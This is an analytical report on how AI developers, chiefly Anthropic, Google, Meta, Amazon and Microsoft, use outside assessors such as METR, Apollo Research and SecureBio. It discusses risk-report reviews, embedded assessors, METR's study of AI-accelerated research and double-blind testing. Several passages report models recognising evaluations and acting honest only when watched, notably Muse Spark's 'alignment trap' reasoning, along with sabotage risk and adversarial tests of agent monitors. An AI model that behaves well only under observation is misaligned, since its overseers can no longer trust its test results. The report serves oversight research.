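METR's published work on Anthropic was once mostly evaluations of single models. Its *Featured Research* page lists several between 2023 and April 2025, when METR reported on Claude 3.7, and then no other Anthropic model until Opus 5.5. Between those two reports, the page lists reviews of Anthropic's risk documents and a test of the company's systems for monitoring AI agents. The list isn't a full record of outside testing, but it suggests that METR's attention has moved from the models to the company.

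That move makes sense because records of how a model behaves in ordinary work inside the company are harder to dismiss than good behaviour in a test it may have recognised. In November 2026, three researchers writing in METR's *Notes* had AI agents explore 19 alignment tests and 36 capability tests. Recent models were increasingly able to distinguish the two kinds of test, often because the setting looked fake.

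In March 2026, METR spent three weeks adversarially testing the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own agents. This went beyond the Forum's suggestions, which cover the safeguards around a model but not this kind of internal monitoring.

### Reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic publishes long risk reports in which it argues that the danger from its models is acceptably low. METR's reviews of these reports are good examples of what the Forum calls holistic review.

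The first, in October 2025, dealt with a pilot report on sabotage, meaning harmful actions a model takes on its own against its developers' intentions. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) rated the risk of sabotage contributing to a catastrophe as "very low, but not fully negligible". METR agreed that the risk was low.

METR (2025) worked from unredacted material, including a draft critique by Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing Team, samples of data from alignment tests, and the evidence Anthropic had used to decide that Claude Opus 4 was below a threshold for autonomy. METR also asked Anthropic to complete a checklist confirming the assumptions that METR expected its assessment to depend on. This is a sensible way to handle facts that an assessor can't observe from documents, because a false answer would be a lie rather than an omission. But METR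 couldn't publish Anthropic's answers.

METR's second review, *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (March 2026), covered a similar report on Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic was still revising. METR reviewed two versions and promised to update its review if changes to the final public text affected its opinions. Without that promise, Anthropic could have cited METR's verdict in support of a text METR had never read. METR found the evidence generally clear but wanted more analysis in some places.

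The third review was much harsher. The section of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report on the danger of AI automating AI research relied partly on a survey of how staff used the company's models. "We do not think the report adequately supports its conclusion," METR (2026) wrote in May. It criticised the survey's sample size, framing and questions, and cited its own earlier research on how badly calibrated answers to such surveys tend to be. It also objected that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before it could do all of it.

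However, by the time this criticism came, Anthropic already had Claude Mythos Preview, a stronger model than those reviewed. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) notes that both the report and the review applied only to Opus 4.6 and weaker models.

The next risk report, from August 2026, is 186 pages long and covers misalignment in high-stakes settings, automated research, and chemical and biological weapons, according to *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*. Each section has an outside reviewer. METR published its review of the misalignment section on 20 October and of the research section on 5 November, and SecureBio is reviewing the weapons section. But Anthropic had published the report by mid-August and released Opus 5.5 before either of METR's reviews came out, so no outside opinion on the company's reasoning had been published before its next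 big release.

Anthropic gave the assessors in these reviews roughly the access the Forum suggests for holistic review, though access to the raw data and internal critique probably went somewhat further. METR's main contribution was to publish its disagreement in its own words, which the Forum doesn't require a developer to allow.

Anthropic chooses its reviewers. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the company's directors, could also request an outside review but hadn't done so by August, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* in his newsletter *Don't Worry About the Vase*. Reviewers working for the trust would depend less on the managers whose decisions they review.

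### Amodei's pledge and the embedded assessors

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September 2026. He urged the industry to "slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models" so that safety measures could catch up (quoted in Scripps News, *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*). He also proposed that AI companies embed outside assessors and give them access like an employee's, and he committed Anthropic to doing this.

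The terms took about a month to settle. In mid-October, Reuters reported that both Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish because they feared published findings would reveal trade secrets. Anthropic then became more open in the negotiations, according to a person familiar with them. The day before Anthropic announced the result, METR publicly proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, publish assessments promptly, and be transparent about redactions and limits on access.

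Under the arrangement announced on 15 October, six METR employees have company hardware, office space and access to internal systems. UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access* reports that Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with them as with colleagues who work on alignment risks. Anthropic's approach contrasts with OpenAI's list of approved interviewees.

METR may publish assessments of Anthropic's risks, incidents and safety practices without prior approval, as CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reported. Anthropic can require redactions only in narrow categories, such as customer data, legally privileged information and details of model architecture. METR can publicly dispute a redaction if it doesn't reveal what was removed.

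Anthropic compared the arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators station permanent inspectors inside the largest banks. The comparison fits the inspectors' daily access but not their authority. A bank can't choose its regulator or dismiss its inspectors, whereas Anthropic picked METR and has no legal duty to keep it.

METR is the only assessor with this much access. Anthropic is developing three tiers:

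| Tier | Access | Publication | Known assessor |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Enough for a narrowly defined investigation | Anthropic must approve | SecureBio |
| Second | More information | No approval needed, but Anthropic can redact and the assessor can publicly challenge redactions | None named |
| Third | Similar to an employee's | Similar to the second tier | METR |

SecureBio does holistic review, on terms that would fit comfortably within the Forum's guidance. It had already published a pilot review of the weapons section of the previous risk report. Anthropic could block publication of its next review, so readers couldn't infer much if none appeared. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and publication rights after that review.

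Faculty, which Accenture owns, is to work on model evaluations, adversarial testing and checks of whether models behave as intended. Most of this work would count as robustness assessment if Faculty chooses the methods, or as supplementation if it mainly adds staff to Anthropic's own testing. Anthropic is also in talks with Hugging Face.

METR's embedded staff can review safety arguments, investigate problems of their own choosing, and observe whether the company does what its policies require. This work doesn't fit any one of the Forum's three functions, and none of them covers observing whether a company follows its policies. The staff's access is far beyond the Forum's minimum and close to what GovAI recommends.

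Deep access also makes an assessor a more attractive target for thieves. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its publicly accessible systems, though METR believes they reached no sensitive information. Requiring METR's staff to use Anthropic's hardware is a reasonable precaution that needn't limit what they can examine.

Amodei later published *We Must Pace the Frontier: Part 2*, which Mowshowitz describes as a five-part plan for AI legislation, together with steps Anthropic had already taken towards it on its own. Legislation could require the company to keep giving assessors access even if it changed its mind, which the October arrangement can't do.

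### METR's study of research speed

METR's largest published project at Anthropic began before the embedding and is formally separate from it. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR investigated whether the company's models were improving faster than before, and how much of any acceleration was due to AI. If AI systems help build better AI systems, which then help even more, dangerous abilities could arrive before anyone has prepared for them.

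METR saw measurements from pretraining (the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns from huge amounts of text) and from reinforcement learning. It saw how much computing power each area of training used, Anthropic's analyses of the acceleration, and forecasts for future models, according to METR's summary as reposted in German in uncutnews' *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*. METR also interviewed staff.

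The data also included benchmark results for unreleased models. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, three of these, which METR calls Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, finished training between July and October. An assessor who could see only released models would have missed the most recent part of the trend.

METR's main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks on one scale. METR found that the scores of Anthropic's models rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

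METR's overall estimate, which also draws on other evidence, is about 2, but METR thinks the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) lists several of METR's reasons for caution. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate progress on messier work. The earlier rate may also have been unusually low. For example, if the index rose 10 points a year before October 2025 and 19 points a year afterwards, the acceleration would be 1.9 times. If a more typical earlier rate was 12 points, it would be about 1.6 times.

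METR is confident that the computing power used for training didn't start growing faster, which rules out the most obvious cause of the acceleration. It attributes about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI in research, though it considers this number very uncertain. On a simple reading, if the rate of progress doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI alone would have raised the rate to 1.8 times what it was before. If the overall rate rose to 1.3 times its earlier level, the same calculation gives about 1.2 for AI alone, and if it tripled, 2.6.

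Staff gave much higher figures. In informal polls on Slack, users of Anthropic's best internal model put their own productivity at about 12 times what it would have been without AI. METR treated this as very weak evidence, because people answered with little effort and because one person's gain doesn't carry over to the whole company. Suppose half the time needed to improve a model goes on staff work, which AI makes 12 times faster, and the other half on training runs, which it doesn't shorten at all. The project would then take

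0.5 + 0.5/12 ≈ 0.54

of the original time, so it would go only about 1.85 times as fast. Even a truthful answer of 12 is therefore compatible with METR's much lower estimate.

Most of the help comes from AI assisting human researchers, although METR saw signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon matter more. In May, METR had accused Anthropic of overlooking this kind of large acceleration well before full automation.

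METR saw no evidence of bottlenecks in algorithms, computing or data that would prevent further progress over the next 12 months. It isn't confident in this conclusion, because its understanding of the possible bottlenecks changed several times during the assessment.

The study was closest to an open-ended robustness assessment, since METR chose how to interpret the data and could reach its own conclusions. But the Forum describes such work as testing models, while METR measured the pace of a company's research. METR's access also went far beyond anything in the guidance. The study's weak point was that METR depended on Anthropic for the index and the underlying records, so an error in either could also make METR's result wrong.

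### What Anthropic removed

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from the study, and it removed much of the evidence METR considered most informative. That right is much narrower under the embedded team's terms, so Anthropic would probably have more trouble redacting as much in future reports.

METR could publish its overall conclusions about risk, and could disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them. It included a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, so readers know roughly where the gaps are. But METR says the public still has to rely on its judgement far more than is ideal. Much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic were unsure how to fit it together.

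Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He conceded that they make METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details are commercially sensitive and that publishing the causes of the speed-up "risks handing out a roadmap for others to go faster".

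That is a reasonable argument for keeping the details from competitors, but a developer could use it about almost any strong evidence on this question, because evidence of why research is accelerating could help others accelerate theirs. Anthropic could keep the details secret and still make the result easier to trust by showing the same evidence to a second assessor, who would publish only whether they agreed with METR.

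There are some reasons to believe METR anyway. According to Mowshowitz in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR's team hadn't expected to find a substantial acceleration, so it probably wasn't looking to confirm what it already thought. McCandlish wrote that many of METR's conclusions match his own. His agreement is harder to weigh because Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public, and rapid progress might attract regulators as well as investors.

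News coverage contrasted METR's finding with Amodei's call for a slowdown, but the finding is poor evidence of whether Anthropic has slowed down since that call. METR compared the year after October 2025 with the period before it, and Amodei made his call only near the end of that year.

### METR's figures and Anthropic's own

Anthropic had published its own estimates of how much AI sped up its research. In its August risk report, the company said the work was significantly faster, but that it didn't yet believe it was going twice as fast as it would without AI, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). Anthropic put the speed-up at 1.5 times or more in the September system card for Opus 5.5, and at 1.7 times in the card for Haiku 5.5.

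METR's 1.9 is higher than the 1.7 because METR included the newer unreleased models. The difference is small, and 1.7 is well inside METR's confidence interval. The extra models may matter more for the shape of the trend. Mowshowitz notes that someone looking only at public models could see steady progress apart from a single jump when Mythos appeared, but that the internal models make this reading hard to defend.

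The August statement doesn't clearly contradict METR's estimate either. Anthropic compared its research with what it would be without AI, while METR compared the present with the past, and the part METR attributes to AI comes to about 1.8. But METR had read the private version of the August report, and when it reviewed the research section, it found that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", as quoted in KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. Only a reviewer who had seen both versions could have discovered this, and it is probably the best argument for holistic review in METR's work with Anthropic.

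The disagreement may have practical consequences because Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has a threshold for "dramatic acceleration" of AI research. Ajeya Cotra of METR wrote that, from her reading of the policy and her colleagues' report, Anthropic seemed to have crossed it already. This was her own view, not a formal finding of the study. Anthropic decides whether it has crossed the threshold, and McCandlish said the company would publish its own analysis of the acceleration, including where it stands against the policy.

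## How have Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta worked with outside assessors?

All four companies have brought in outside experts but have published much less about this work than OpenAI and Anthropic have. Google has named several assessors and tried testing models with secret questions. Meta has published an awkward finding by Apollo Research, and Amazon has had METR and others check its test results. Microsoft mostly describes partnerships with institutes and universities, without saying who tested which model.

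If a company publishes nothing about an outside assessment, there may not have been one, or it may have been done under a confidentiality agreement. A few lines of disclosure would usually settle the matter, and could hold as much detail as Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) gives for OpenAI. It lists the company's outside testers and the risks each one covered, and records that the longest continuous access before release lasted between two and three weeks and that at least one tester had a helpful-only or base version of the model.

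### Google's late disclosures

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 without a model card, although it had promised at a 2024 summit in Seoul to be open about its risk assessments. A spokesperson for Google DeepMind, the division that develops Gemini, told Fortune (2025) that the model had undergone "internal development evaluations and assurance evaluations" before its release, which left open whether anyone outside Google had tested it. Google later confirmed that it had shared the model with the UK AI Security Institute only after the release, so there was a gap in external testing as well as in disclosure.

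With Gemini 3, the gap was at least partly in what Google disclosed. Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), published in November, covered weapons, cyberattacks, AI research and harmful manipulation, and took an exploratory approach to misalignment. A commenter on thezvi's review of the model complained that Google hadn't named the institutions that tested it. In December, Google DeepMind (2025) named Apollo Research, Vaultis and Dreadnode among the experts who test its models, "including Gemini 3". It credited them as a group, so we can't tell from this which of them looked at which risk.

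### What the STREAM comparison found

Companies can publish test results without the details readers need to interpret them. In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) checked three model reports from spring 2025 against STREAM, a checklist of 28 criteria for reporting chemical and biological tests. The criteria cover details such as how many questions a test has, which safeguards were switched on, and how well human experts do.

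The best-documented test in OpenAI's o3 report at least partly met 11 of the 20 criteria that applied to it. The equivalent figures were 11 of 23 for Anthropic's Claude 4 report and 5 of 19 for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro report.

Google included labelled confidence intervals for a virology test, which the other two companies left out. But it compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models, so readers could see that the new model was somewhat better than the old ones, but not whether any of them was good enough to worry about. Reed and colleagues added human experts' scores and found that Gemini 2.5 Pro beat the experts on three of the six tests and plausibly matched them on the other three. This comparison slightly favours the model, because the experts answered a harder version of the virology questions.

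An easier version of a test can miss a real improvement between models. OpenAI reported the same score, 59%, for o3 and its predecessor o1 on a form of the virology test with one correct answer per question. SecureBio, which built the test, later ran both models on a harder form, in which a model must pick out every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% while o1 scored 35%.

None of the three reports gave a sample question, a full account of the elicitation, or a concrete description of the results that would have changed the company's conclusion. Reed and colleagues suggest that a company with good reasons for secrecy could show the details to an independent third party, who would then vouch for them publicly. The Forum would call this a methodology review.

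The comparison is a limited guide to outside assessment because it leaves out red teaming and studies of how much a model helps novices. Reed and colleagues also helped to write STREAM, and they acknowledge that some of their scores are matters of judgement. They chose these reports because they were relatively detailed, and they note that some other companies had published too little to compare, so Google's low score does not put it last in the industry.

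In a later comparison, *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims*, Samadi finds that the reports on Claude 4 and Meta's Muse Spark describe external evaluations much more explicitly than reports from the GPT-4 era did. Google spread its case for Gemini 3 Pro across a model card, a safety report and a methodology supplement.

### Gemini 4 Argon

Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September 2026 and at first released it only to a vetted group of cybersecurity experts. According to AFP's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns*, Google voluntarily gave the US government early access and planned to gather testers' feedback before releasing the model widely. On 13 October, Dragan and Popa (2026) presented Google's approach to the model's safety in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*.

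There were strong reasons to have outsiders test Google's Argon model. According to thezvi in *Gemini 4 Argon*, Google couldn't rule out that the model, without mitigations, was approaching its thresholds for helping with cyberattacks, providing dangerous biological information, and evading human oversight.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has separate sections on independent external testing for three kinds of risk: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Each section takes up about one of the report's 217 pages, while Google's own assessment of the manipulation threshold takes up about eleven. A page is enough to give an assessor's main result, but probably not to describe its methods in enough detail for another expert to check them. The sections on evading oversight and on automating AI research have no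 heading for external testing, though outsiders may still have tested for those risks.

The Indian Express reported that the UK AI Security Institute was evaluating Argon in October under a voluntary agreement. Google's vetted users already had the model by then. A phased release like this can help assessors by giving them time to test a finished model before the public gets it. The vetted users aren't a substitute for assessors, however. Some used Argon to find a serious flaw in software that hospitals use, which is evidence of the model's ability, but they weren't looking for flaws in Argon's own safeguards.

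*From Reactive Containment to Proactive Assurance* (2026) reports that Google has also used Irregular for hacking tests, including tests in May 2026 in which Gemini reached the systems of three real organisations.

In the newsletter, thezvi found some of Argon's results hard to interpret because Google compared the model sometimes with Gemini 3.8 Flash and sometimes with Gemini 3.1 Pro, and thinks Google picked whichever made Argon look better. An outside reviewer who saw a draft could have asked Google to use the same comparison throughout.

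In 2025, Google told the OECD that it "may use additional external evaluators" if it needs their expertise to judge how close a model is to a threshold. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* provides for involving outsiders "where required or appropriate". Both statements leave the decision with Google. With Argon, Google said that it had expanded its reporting because rapid progress calls for more transparency and accountability to the public.

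### The double-blind pilot

Google's best-documented work with outside assessors is an August 2026 pilot that kept their questions secret from the company. Assessors who test a model through the developer's interface normally send their questions in a form the developer can read.

*Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes a pilot in which the model and the questions both went into a secure enclave on Google Cloud, a sealed environment where cryptographic checks confirm that each side's material stays private. Google's partners were Singapore's AI Safety Institute, the privacy non-profit OpenMined, the auditing research institute AVERI, and the benchmark-building consortium MLCommons.

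The partners published a joint technical report the same day, with thirty authors led by OpenMined's Andrew Trask. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) reports no known case of a developer handing over a frontier model's unencrypted weights so that an assessor could protect a benchmark. The sealed environment makes such a handover unnecessary.

The pilot is a real advance on the earlier small-scale trial by Anthropic and the UK institute. It tested Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, which Isaac and colleagues generously call "frontier class". Google had marketed it as the fastest and cheapest model in the Gemini 2.5 family, which the company had already replaced. The pilot showed that the method works on a commercial product, but the public learned little from it about the risks of Google's strongest models.

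The method still required the assessors to put some trust in Google's infrastructure, because the test ran on Google's cloud. Google also can't point out a faulty question if it can't see the questions. Unless someone else reviews the test, a low score caused by a missing file might be mistaken for a lack of ability.

Isaac and colleagues say that Google works with outside partners to find its blind spots, and that contracts and a ban on logging had already kept assessors' questions confidential. With the new method, assessors no longer have to rely on those promises alone, which should matter most to government bodies with classified tests.

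### Meta

Before Meta released Muse Spark in April 2026, Apollo Research tested a near-final version. Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* says Apollo found the highest rate of evaluation awareness it had observed in any model. Muse Spark often identified a scenario as an "alignment trap" and reasoned that it should behave honestly because someone was evaluating it.

Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of ordinary situations but never when it detects a test, and it detects 80% of tests. It will then misbehave in only 2% of test scenarios, so an assessor who runs 100 independent scenarios has about a 13% chance of seeing no misbehaviour (0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.13). If the model never detected a test, that chance would be about 0.003%.

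Meta then did its own analysis and found evidence that the awareness had affected the model's behaviour in 3 of 20 evaluations, none of which concerned dangerous capabilities or had influenced the decision to launch. Most of the effect appeared in external evaluations whose materials were public, which may have made them easier for the model to recognise. If so, assessors have another reason to keep their tests secret.

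Meta deserves credit for publishing a result that made its own tests look less reliable. But the reassurance came from Meta, not Apollo. Meta had concluded that Muse Spark lacked the autonomous abilities and hazardous tendencies that a loss-of-control scenario would require. Evaluation awareness casts the most doubt on the conclusion about tendencies, so it would have been worth having an outsider check the follow-up too.

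Meta then released a version that spends more effort on reasoning before it answers. According to Meta's *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety & Preparedness Report*, the company ran only a subset of its evaluations, chosen for a model that would run in Meta's own products without external tools. The extra reasoning improved the model's performance on chemistry and biology tasks that could also help an attacker. Meta kept its "high risk" rating for the unmitigated model, checked that the existing safeguards still worked, and again rated the remaining risk "moderate or lower".

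Relying on earlier work is reasonable when two models are very similar. But a model that reasons for longer may have more opportunity to work out that it is being tested, so Apollo's result for the first version may not hold for the second.

Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* states that the model is also available to outside developers through an API. This makes it easier for researchers to test the released model without a special arrangement with Meta, though only in the form customers get.

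University of Maryland's *UMD Framework Used to Test Safety of Meta’s New AI Model* describes how Muse Spark was also tested with PropensityBench, which the university helped to develop. The test gives a model simulated access to risky tools and measures how often it chooses to use them, for instance by overriding an industrial safety warning. This is useful to measure, but using a university's test does not amount to an outside assessment if the developer runs it, because the developer still controls the setup and the elicitation.

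Meta says in *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) that it takes this approach because protections have to keep pace with the models' abilities. This general reason supports more testing as models improve, but not specifically testing by outsiders.

### Amazon

Amazon has used outsiders mainly to check its own results. For Nova 2.0 Lite, one of four Nova 2 models, it asked Nemesys Insights to review the tests on weapons and METR to review those on automated AI research. The reviewers looked at results, scoring rubrics and notes from the judges who rated the model's answers. Amazon concluded that the model was more capable than its predecessor but still within the company's safety thresholds. Neither review covered cyberattacks, the third risk Amazon tested for.

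Amazon has also described giving assessors its prompts and the model's answers, and asking for a final opinion on whether the model was safe enough to release. This is what the Forum calls confirmation, close to a methodology review with some holistic review added. The assessors gave their opinion before the release, when it could still affect the decision, but they were judging tests that Amazon had run. If Amazon's staff had given the model poor tools, a reviewer might have suspected from the transcripts that a better setup would raise the score, but couldn't have measured by how much without running the model.

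Amazon's *Frontier Model Safety Framework* also thanks METR for earlier feedback, given while the company was writing the policy. This probably made METR a better-informed reviewer, but it also meant METR was checking results against a policy it had helped improve.

Some of Amazon's other outside testing covers more ordinary risks. The AI safety company Alice says it attacked Nova Premier before its public release, across eight categories that include safety, fairness, privacy and security. Amazon wanted a specialist partner because automated tests alone can miss some adversarial attacks, and because it wanted outside validation before the model reached business customers. The Forum would call this adversarial testing, though much of it dealt with risks that frontier frameworks don't cover. Alice reports that Nova was safer than its competitors in these tests, but its account is a case study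 meant to attract more customers, so the ranking is hard to rely on without the underlying data.

Chatterbox Labs, which makes software for automated safety testing, took part earlier in development. According to an account published by Red Hat, Chatterbox's tests were run frequently while Amazon was building the Nova models, including on early checkpoints. Unlike a single test just before release, repeated testing can show which change in training made a model less safe. This work is closer to supplementation than to an independent check, because its main purpose is to help the developer improve the model.

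Amazon hosts an account of the same project that describes sharing an unfinished model with an outside vendor as "tedious". Amazon's official policy, given in its *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework* submission, is more general. The company says it uses independent outside expertise "where appropriate", and it also mentions rewards for people who report security flaws and funding for academic research.

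### Microsoft

Microsoft's work with outside groups is harder to connect to particular models. Its *Responsible AI in 2026* describes work with the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and with government institutes in Australia, Singapore and the UK. The stated purpose is to strengthen the science and practice of evaluation. Microsoft has also set up an External Red Team Alliance with 18 universities on six continents to learn more about the most important risks.

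These partnerships could lead to better tests, and some of the partners may have examined Microsoft's own models. But a joint project on how to evaluate AI is not an assessment of a model. A partnership can be counted as an assessment here only if it is clear, at least, which model the partner tested and what it tested for.

Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) gives outside experts a clearer role. They inform the risk models that guide the company's red teaming and evaluations. These risk models set out who might misuse an AI system, how they might do it, and what currently limits them. The experts' input is supplementation and can prevent a company from testing for the wrong thing, but the experts don't check whether the finished model is safe.

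The word "external" can also mislead. Microsoft's *MAI-Cyber-1-Flash Model Card* reports "extensive internal evaluations" of a model that helps find and fix software flaws, along with results on "external" cyber benchmarks, which are published tests rather than tests by outsiders. On one of them, CyberGym, the score of Microsoft's whole system for finding flaws rose from 88.4% to 95.95% when the new model replaced most of the older ones. This is good evidence that the model is useful to defenders, but an assessor would also want to know how much it could help an attacker and whether the safeguards would stop one.

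Microsoft's *MAI-thinking-1 model card* describes the models in its Azure range as "secure and managed by Microsoft". The phrase refers to how customers buy and run the models, so it isn't evidence about whether MAI-thinking-1 has dangerous abilities.

Microsoft is also an assessor. The Future of Life Institute lists Microsoft's AI Red Team among the outside testers of OpenAI's models, responsible for severe risks, harmful content and psychological harms. However, Microsoft is a major investor in OpenAI and sells its models, so it has a large financial interest in their success.

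Microsoft says it publishes because trust depends on effective governance, and its *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026) promises "openness about our progress and priorities". Microsoft could easily keep that promise by naming the assessors of each MAI model, if there were any.

### Auditors and embedded assessors

Of the four companies, only Google and Meta are due to hire an external auditor under the White House accord. Reuters didn't name an auditor for either in its account of the companies' meeting with officials on 3 December.

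It is also unclear whether any of the four has accepted embedded assessors, as OpenAI and Anthropic have. Google and Meta could comply with the accord without them, since it requires only an external auditor or evaluator. However, the model testing described above would not be enough. Apollo's work on Muse Spark examined the model's behavior, while the accord's auditor is supposed to check whether the company's own controls work.
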